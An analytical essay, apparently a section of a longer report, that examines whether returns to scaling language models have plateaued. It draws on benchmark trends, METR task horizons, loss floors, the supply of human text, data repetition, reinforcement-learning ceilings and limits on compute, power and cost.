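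The claim that progress stopped in 2024 is therefore false. Epoch AI finds that the best score began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, the month Marcus first said that returns were diminishing. Progress has also continued since GPT-6 Astra. On a separate index, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra and second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

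Orion became GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It scored 8 points higher than the latest version of GPT-4o, so the larger pretraining run had improved the model. But it scored 5 points below o1, which was two months older. Grok 3 likewise scored 8 points higher than Grok 2. Marcus found real mistakes in Grok 3, but they were evidence of unreliability rather than a plateau.

Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024. Ord cites an estimate that training compute has grown fourfold each year. If that growth has continued, each further 14 points has come with four times as much compute as the previous 14, so returns to compute have still diminished.

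### Task lengths and saturated tests

The research organisation METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-4's horizon was about three and a half minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which lists METR's figures as of October 2026, gives 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months later.

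The uncertainty is large because METR has few tasks that long. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The model's horizon at 80% success was only about 70 minutes, barely more than GPT-5.2's 66, so progress between the two models can look like a doubling or almost nothing, depending on the required success rate. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could establish only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. METR doesn't measure every new model, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, so if the curve flattened there, the cause could be a lack of longer tasks.

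The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and part of the early exponential growth came from using human time as the unit.

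By November 2026 METR was using additional methods. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring that progress.

Scores on some individual tests have risen from near zero to near 100%. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% when the test appeared in July 2025, according to QbitAI (2026), *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had scored 98% by September 2026. Epoch AI had by then replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but the correction cannot account for a difference this large.

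OpenAI reports that scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people can solve, rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in six months, with GPT-6 Astra achieving the higher score. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, obtained the 99.9% score using software that applies OpenAI's methods for managing the model's context. With the foundation's standard software, the same model scored 62.7%. The 37-point difference came from the software around the network, since the network's parameters were unchanged.

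### Performance at work

The sceptical argument has changed since 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam accepted that AI systems are impressive but argued that benchmarks greatly overstate what they can do in practice. Benchmarks need answers that a computer can mark right or wrong, so they favour clear-cut tasks over the messy ones that fill most working days. Using data OpenAI and Google had released about their own use of AI, he found that the length of real tasks completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's curve implied.

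OpenAI's figures also show continued improvement. Its *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate doubled, from 23% to 46%, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and rose from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. The agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, well short of a 16-hour horizon, so Naam's gap is real, but their success rate was rising too quickly to have reached a plateau.

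Epoch AI tried the leading models on its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six tested met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. This supports Marcus's 2022 point that a rising measure may fail to capture what matters. It doesn't show that scaling has stopped helping, since a model can improve for years before it reaches a fixed standard.

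### What changed besides scale

Developers changed much more than the size of their networks between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the ECI. If compute alone determined the score, it should have fallen. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to bets on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but does not say how much each contributed.

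Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at problems and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Its effect is unusually clear in R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built from the same pretrained network as its earlier model V3. Epoch AI gives V3 a score of 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, a score of 139.7, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. The gain of 6.6 points equals almost half a year's progress at the frontier and required no additional parameters or new pretraining.

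Reasoning models also use more compute each time they answer. Obsolete quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown on an extreme example from poker, in which letting a program spend 20 seconds on a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it for 100,000 times longer. Poker has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the trade-off will be different elsewhere. But any comparison between an old model that answers at once and a new one that reasons for minutes mixes the effects of training compute with those of the compute used to answer.

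That deliberation can be expensive. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost an average of $26.54 per task to reach its leading score of 65 on Artificial Analysis's index. It generated almost four times as many tokens as the median competing system. But the price of a given level of performance keeps falling. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper model, matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15% of the cost per task less than three months after Astra's release. A record score is therefore weak evidence about the return to training unless we also know how much was spent on the test.

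Better algorithms and data can also compensate for a smaller model. Meta's Llama 3 8B, released only nine months after Llama 2 70B, had about a ninth of the parameters but scored slightly higher on the ECI (116.3 against 113.6). The scores' uncertainty intervals overlap, but even equal scores would mean that the newer methods and larger training set had made up for most of the missing parameters.

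Estimates of the overall effect vary. Thompson and colleagues' tenfold saving every three years is a factor of about 2.2 a year, while the Epoch AI estimate that Ord cites is a factor of 3. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If training compute grows fourfold a year, better algorithms would account for 36% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale by the first estimate and 44% by the second. Both estimates come from before 2026, when AI systems began to do a substantial part of the research.

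Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could come from using AI in research and development. METR also saw no diminishing returns strong enough to prevent further acceleration. The faster pace is clearest when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. With public models alone, thezvi concedes, one could argue that capabilities jumped once in 2026 and the rate otherwise stayed the same.

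Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Globaia adds that METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

Anthropic's safety policy requires a similar separation of causes. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, progress meets the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" if it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI's own work rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Even if she is right,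 this test separates AI's research work from other inputs but does not measure the return to parameters and data, because the AI systems may be finding better algorithms, preparing better data or making larger runs possible.

### Comparisons that come closer

Models of different sizes from one family allow a better comparison, since their developer trained them by similar methods at about the same time. Meta trained its three Llama 3.1 models on roughly the same amount of text. Epoch AI's scores for them are:

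| Parameters | ECI | 90% interval | Gain per doubling of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 115.4 | 104.2–121.4 | |
| 70 billion | 125.5 | 120.1–127.3 | 3.2 |
| 405 billion | 129.0 | 124.7–130.8 | 1.4 |

The gain from each doubling falls by more than half, as one would expect when the network grows and the data does not. With Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, the size term in the Chinchilla formula slows similarly, falling by 0.09 nats in the first step and 0.04 in the second. The last two intervals overlap, so the second gain is uncertain, and three models are too few to establish a curve. Still, a larger network did better on the same amount of data, with no sign of the reversal that the VC argument predicts.

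OpenAI made the most useful disclosure about frontier models in November 2026, when it published its base models' log-perplexity. A base model is a network after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the test loss, so log-perplexity is the loss itself. A loss of 1.94 nats, for instance, gives a perplexity of about 7, equivalent to guessing among seven equally likely tokens. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed log-perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards.

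*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by thezvi, reports little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 was very large. An unreleased model was better still.

If the measurements are right, they help explain the disagreement of 2024. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, the ECI rose by 27 points while pretraining loss barely changed, so thezvi concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training and the shift to reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The people who reported disappointing pretraining and those who saw rapid progress could both have been describing OpenAI accurately. The later improvement counts against a permanent plateau in pretraining, at least at the level reached in 2024.

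However, a flat loss between 2023 and 2025 does not prove that larger runs had stopped working, because a developer that uses better methods to make a smaller, cheaper model with the same loss will also produce a flat line. The measurements may be distorted too. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer divides the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well will have an 11% higher loss per token, which could hide a real improvement. thezvi reports that it is unclear whether the graph corrects for this. Toby Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had only a small amount of unseen text to test on.

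Base-model loss is unaffected by reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but it still combines the effects of size, data and better pretraining methods. A METR employee quoted by thezvi said that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently, not from using more of it. To isolate the return to scale, a developer would have to publish the parameters, tokens and loss of several large models trained with the same methods, as Hoffmann and colleagues did for models of up to 16 billion parameters.

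## Where a plateau would fall

Test loss cannot fall below the irreducible loss, so it must eventually level off. Developers may reach other limits first, because the amount of human-written text is limited, reinforcement learning may become too expensive, and chips, electricity and money are scarce.

### The floor in the formula

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model's expected loss is exactly the irreducible loss plus a penalty for any difference between the model's probabilities and the true ones. The irreducible loss is the entropy of the next token given the text before it. If two words are equally likely to come next, a perfect predictor has an average loss of 0.693 nats, while a model that gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% averages 0.916. Scaling can remove the penalty of 0.223 but not the irreducible 0.693.

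Hoffmann and colleagues estimate the irreducible loss, E in the Chinchilla formula, at 1.69 nats per token, and the re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues puts it at 1.82. Hoffmann and colleagues interpret E as the entropy of natural text, as does *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026). But natural text has no single entropy, because legal boilerplate is easier to predict than conversation, and any text is easier to predict for a reader who has seen more of it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) measures how next-token entropy falls as the preceding context gets longer. Different architectures converge on the same curve, so the decline is a property of the dataset. A floor estimated from short contexts is therefore too high for a model that uses longer ones.

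The unit matters too, because loss per token depends on the tokenizer. Bits per byte avoids this problem by measuring loss against the length of the text. At four bytes per token, a typical figure for English, the two values of E are about 0.61 and 0.66 bits per byte. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates from publicly released models to a floor of 0.593, using contexts of 512 bytes. The best model in that comparison, Kimi-K2-Base, reached 0.638, which is below the converted floor of 0.66. The test texts differ, so this doesn't refute the re-fit, but it shows that a floor from one dataset doesn't carry over to another. Only the 0.638 is a measurement, and a model's measured loss can set an upper limit on the floor for that text but not a lower one.

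The estimated floor also depends on the formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits two formulas to models trained on program code. The Chinchilla formula gives a clearly positive floor, while the newer Farseer law gives one close to zero. The paper argues that a zero floor is possible because a passage of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a dataset, so the next token is certain within that dataset. But a programmer who had typed the same 4,095 tokens could have continued in several ways, and the loss on new code includes that uncertainty.

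*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows how much the other constants depend on the floor. For six Pythia models, leaving the floor out of the fit changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the squared error by almost a factor of ten. Researchers also need to know the floor more precisely as models approach it. If a model's loss is 0.25 nats above the floor, an error of 0.05 in the floor changes the estimated excess by 20%. If the loss is 0.06 nats above, the same error changes it by more than 80%.

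A model that reached the floor might not have reached the limit of its ability. Loss is an average over all tokens, and few of them depend on difficult reasoning. Suppose one token in a thousand does, such as the result at the end of a calculation, and a model gives the correct token a probability of 10%. Raising this to 90% lowers the average loss by only 0.0022 nats, far less than the uncertainty in any estimate of the floor. Kaplan and colleagues make a similar point by imagining random tokens added to the text. These would raise the loss by a constant without making the model worse, so the distance from the floor is more meaningful than the loss itself, and a small reduction in that distance could bring a large gain in quality.

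Developers also train models to do more than predict text. A perfect predictor of human writing would make human mistakes as often as people do, while reinforcement learning rewards correct answers even if people rarely give them.

For some tasks, however, the floor limits ability. If several people would label the same document differently, no model can predict one person's label beyond a certain accuracy. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* concludes that neither scaling nor added context can help a firm that needs higher accuracy, and recommends leaving the subjective part of the task to people.

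### An early forecast

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues predicted that their scaling laws would break down at around a trillion parameters. Their law for compute, with an exponent of −0.050, conflicted with their law for data, with an exponent of −0.095, because they recommended using little of any extra compute to train on more data. With ten times as much compute, a network that read each passage once would use only 1.8 times as many tokens. The compute law predicted an 11% lower loss, but under the data law, the lowest loss possible with that many tokens fell by only about 5.5%. With enough compute, the predicted loss would fall below the lowest loss possible with the available data.

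Kaplan and colleagues put the crossing at about 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and 10^4 petaflop-days of compute, or 8.6 × 10^23 operations. They warned that small changes in the exponents could move these numbers by a factor of ten in either direction. They put the loss there at about 1.7 nats. They conjectured that a transformer would at that point have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of the entropy of language.

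Later that year, *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) suggested that loss would keep falling past the crossing as the data grew, but more slowly. Larger networks learn more from each example, but no network can learn more from a dataset than the dataset contains. The compute curve should therefore bend near the crossing and follow the data law.

Hoffmann and colleagues removed most of the conflict by recommending a different split of compute between parameters and data. If data grow as the square root of compute, Kaplan and colleagues' data law lets the loss fall as compute to the power −0.0475, almost as fast as the compute law's −0.050. The conflict cannot arise in the Chinchilla formula, because the loss always exceeds E + B/D^b, the loss of an infinitely large network on the same data. Chinchilla used 5.9 × 10^23 operations, close to the predicted crossing, but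 had 70 billion parameters instead of a trillion. Llama 3.1 405B used more than 40 times the compute at the crossing. The predicted conflict came from a fault in the proportions recommended earlier, which developers fixed by using more text.

*Effective Frontiers* (2026) argues that Kaplan and colleagues' division is best when data are plentiful and the progress of training is the bottleneck, and that Hoffmann and colleagues' division is best when data are the bottleneck.

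The equal division has held up well. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered 115 data points from the Chinchilla paper's chart and again found that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.50. The confidence interval is about 0.045 wide, more than forty times wider than the original. Even so, moving the exponent from 0.50 to either end of this interval changes the data required after a thousandfold increase in compute by only about 17%, so the uncertainty makes little difference to forecasts of how much text developers will need.

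### The stock of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimate how much public text people have written. They estimate that Google's index contains about 250 billion pages, with 7,000 bytes of plain text on each. At four bytes per token, this is about 440 trillion tokens. Their median estimate, which accounts for the uncertainty in each number, is 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

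They then count only the 10% to 40% of web text that is good enough for training, and multiply the stock by between three and five because developers can use the same text several times. This gives an effective stock of about 400 trillion tokens, roughly 25 times the training data of Llama 3.1 405B.

At the time of the estimate, the largest training sets had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in just over four years. Villalobos and colleagues forecast that developers will use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. At 20 tokens per parameter, the stock is enough to train a network with 20 trillion parameters, which would take about 5 × 10^28 operations. Developers who train smaller networks on more text, which makes the networks cheaper to use, would exhaust the stock about a year earlier.

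Such a network would have a loss 0.046 nats above the floor by Hoffmann and colleagues' constants, compared with 0.25 for Chinchilla. By Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, its loss would be 0.021 nats above the floor, compared with 0.16. So if the formula held that far, most of the possible reduction in loss would happen before the text ran out. But this extrapolates to about 85,000 times Chinchilla's compute, and different curves that fit the same runs already disagree widely at 300 times.

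Other sources of data could extend the supply. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private messages and closed platforms would raise the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, which would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Using the messages would also gravely violate people's privacy. Existing images and video would not add enough to prevent a shortage. Ten million people typing eight hours a day could write about 70 trillion words a year, but paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

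AI models can supply much more text. OpenAI's models alone reportedly generated 100 billion words a day when Villalobos and colleagues wrote. This text has been most useful in fields where a computer can check it, such as mathematics and programming. In other fields the evidence is mixed, and models trained repeatedly on their own output can produce more uniform and less realistic text. Villalobos and colleagues still think developers will probably overcome the shortage through synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient training.

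### Training on the same text again

If fresh text runs short, the simplest response is to repeat it. For *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters on different amounts of repeated text. A model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion tokens once. Further repetition helped less and less. In their formula, U unique tokens repeated R times after the first pass are worth

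U + 15U(1 − e^(−R/15))

fresh tokens. Four passes are therefore worth 3.7 passes over fresh text, 16 passes are worth 10.5, and an unlimited number are worth 16. This is a true plateau, because no amount of repetition can take a model beyond it.

The formula is too optimistic about heavy repetition because it assumes that another pass can never raise the loss. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) compared training runs that repeated their text with single passes over the same text and over fresh text. About a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss than the single pass. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes at up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about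 ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter.

They also found a simple formula for the cost of repetition, measured as the extra loss compared with fresh text at equal compute:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

With four passes and 20 unique tokens per parameter, z is 0.15 and the extra loss is about 0.003 bits per byte. With one unique token per parameter, z is 3 and the extra loss is about 0.066. The extra loss grows with the number of parameters per example, as the penalty in VC theory does, but unlike that penalty it is zero if the model sees each token only once.

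With a fixed amount of text, adding compute eventually raises the loss. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted formula gives the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes through the text. Within the range they studied, using more compute than this raises the loss, whether it goes into a larger network or more passes.

However, they used the same training recipe throughout, and a better recipe can move the limit. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how low the loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. With standard settings, the best loss was 3.75 nats, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. When they tuned the training for each size, including a weight decay up to about 30 times the usual value, loss fell steadily as the network grew, and the fitted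 curve levelled off at 3.43 nats.

Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models helped more. Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss would approach 3.17 as the number and size of the models grew without limit. Standard training would need about five times as much data to match this. Part of that gain is extrapolated, but a group of five trained models with 1.4 billion parameters each already matched standard training on 3.75 times as much data. A single small model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit of averaging.

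So even with fixed data, the height of the plateau depends on the method. As the data grew, all of Kim and colleagues' recipes appeared to approach a similar loss floor of between 1.89 and 1.96 nats. But their largest dataset had only 1.6 billion tokens, so nobody knows whether the fivefold reduction in data needed would hold at 400 trillion. They cite estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while pretraining compute quadruples. If parameters and data grow at the same rate, demand for text doubles every year, and a fivefold reduction would postpone a shortage by about 2.3 years.

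Changing the type of model could also help. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models make better use of repeated text than ordinary language models.

### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning generates its own training material, so a shortage of text limits it less. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied its returns in experiments that took more than 400,000 hours of processor time. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured how often it solved 1,000 problems they had held back. They described the pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

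pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the initial pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, the model has made 80% of the possible gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

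That recipe, called ScaleRL, had a ceiling of 0.61, with a margin of error of 0.02 estimated from three repeated runs. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of one large run closely predicted performance over the next 50,000. Khatri and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of a plateau than a curve that only fits past data.

But the ceiling applies only to a particular model, set of problems and training method. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling, as did using more problems in each training step. A much larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a far higher ceiling and surpassed the smaller model's results with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Khatri and colleagues leave it to future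 work to find a law that covers model size, pretraining and reinforcement learning together.

Researchers partly choose the shape of the curve. A pass rate can't exceed 100%, so Khatri and colleagues chose an S-shaped curve, which levels off, and found it gave more stable fits than a power law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped curve with one in which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount. Both fit the measured range almost perfectly, because the plateau usually lies well beyond the compute most training runs use. The forecasts were reliable up to about twice the measured compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. Most runs therefore provide little information about where their ceiling is.

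Toby Ord objects to how much compute reinforcement learning needs. In October 2025 he estimated from OpenAI's published charts that raising a model's score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. The same gain takes only about 100 times as much compute when the model answers. Combining this with other estimates, he concluded that matching the benefit of a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

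Early gains from reinforcement learning took little compute because developers started from almost none. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by a factor of 5.5, and the next tenfold increase raises it nearly tenfold. Ord calculated that another millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, starting from xAI's Grok 4, would take five years of the world's electricity production.

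Ord's estimates are rough because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its original charts, and because the conversion between reinforcement learning and pretraining combines several uncertain ratios. These ratios also change with the method and the model, as Khatri and colleagues' results show. Ord assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's later disclosures suggest that its base models began to improve again with GPT-5.3. He may still be right about the cost of continuing with the methods of 2025. On his argument, developers would stop because of the expense, which could happen well below any ceiling on performance.

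### Compute, power and money

As part of their forecast, Villalobos and colleagues project how much compute developers will be able to afford, based on trends from 2010 to 2022 and allowing for spending of up to 1% of the world's economic output. The projected demand for data follows the historical trend until around 2030 and then slows. They name several possible causes of a slowdown, including chip energy efficiency, manufacturing capacity, cost, and the supply of electricity to data centres. New transmission lines often take many years to plan and build.

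They also cite estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and Google's Gemini Ultra each took around 5 × 10^25 operations to train. Human text runs out at 5 × 10^28 operations, a thousand times as many. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it reaches that level five years after GPT-4's release, again in 2028.

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and costs $40,000 to install, figures typical of the chips in use around 2024. Completing such a run in a year would then take about 4 million chips, 5.5 gigawatts of power and $160 billion. The project would be huge but physically possible, and newer chips would reduce the power required. Halving the remaining excess loss again would take 50 to 90 times as much compute. With the same chips, that would require 280 to 500 gigawatts, or roughly a tenth of the world's electricity.

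If compute stops growing for these reasons, progress will slow even though the returns to scale have not changed. If returns had plateaued, a developer who used ten times more compute would get no better result. Performance over time flattens in both cases, but they look different on a graph of loss against compute. Under a supply limit, new points stop appearing further to the right, while under a plateau they still appear further to the right but no lower.

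Progress could also continue after compute stops growing. If better algorithms alone kept tripling effective compute each year, the excess loss would still halve every 3.6 to 4.1 years. This assumes researchers could keep finding improvements at the same pace without running ever larger experiments.

### Comparing the limits

| Candidate limit | What levels off | Estimated location | Principle or supply | What would move it |
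|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | Loss on a given kind of text | 1.69 to 1.87 nats per token in most fits; near zero in one fit to code | Principle | Different text, longer context |
| Kaplan and colleagues' crossing | Loss when data grow too slowly | About 10^24 operations, within a factor of ten | Neither: a result of the proportions | More data per parameter |
| Human text | The supply of fresh training data | About 4 × 10^14 tokens, between 2026 and 2032 | Supply | Synthetic or private data, more efficient training |
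| Repetition | Loss on a fixed dataset | Repeats worth half of fresh text after 4 to 10 passes | Principle, for fixed data and method | Stronger regularisation, averaging several models |
| Reinforcement learning | Pass rate of a fixed model | 0.61 ± 0.02 for one 8-billion-parameter model | Principle, for a fixed model and method; supply if cost stops it first | Larger models, longer answers, better methods |
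| Compute, power and money | Growth of training runs | Slower growth after about 2030 in one projection | Supply | Better chips, new power plants, higher revenue |
| VC-type capacity limit | Loss as the network grows | No location follows from the theory | Principle, for fixed data | More data, regularisation |

For networks trained on fresh text, the VC-type limit is the least important limit in the table. It is the only one without a predicted location, and the scaling experiments found no sign of it at the ratios of data to network size that developers use. It would matter more if the supply of text ran out, because developers would then have to repeat data while their networks kept growing.

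Chai and Xiong's formula gives a rough estimate of how much repeating data would raise the loss. Suppose developers obtain the effective stock of 400 trillion tokens by training a network of 20 trillion parameters four times on 100 trillion tokens. There are then five unique tokens per parameter, z is 0.6, and repetition adds about 0.012 bits per byte, or 0.03 nats per token. That is similar to the 0.02 to 0.05 nats by which the loss would still exceed the floor under the Chinchilla formula. The estimate assumes the same training recipe and applies a formula from models with at most 361 million parameters to one more than 50,000 times larger. The stronger regularisation that Kim and colleagues used might remove much of the added loss.
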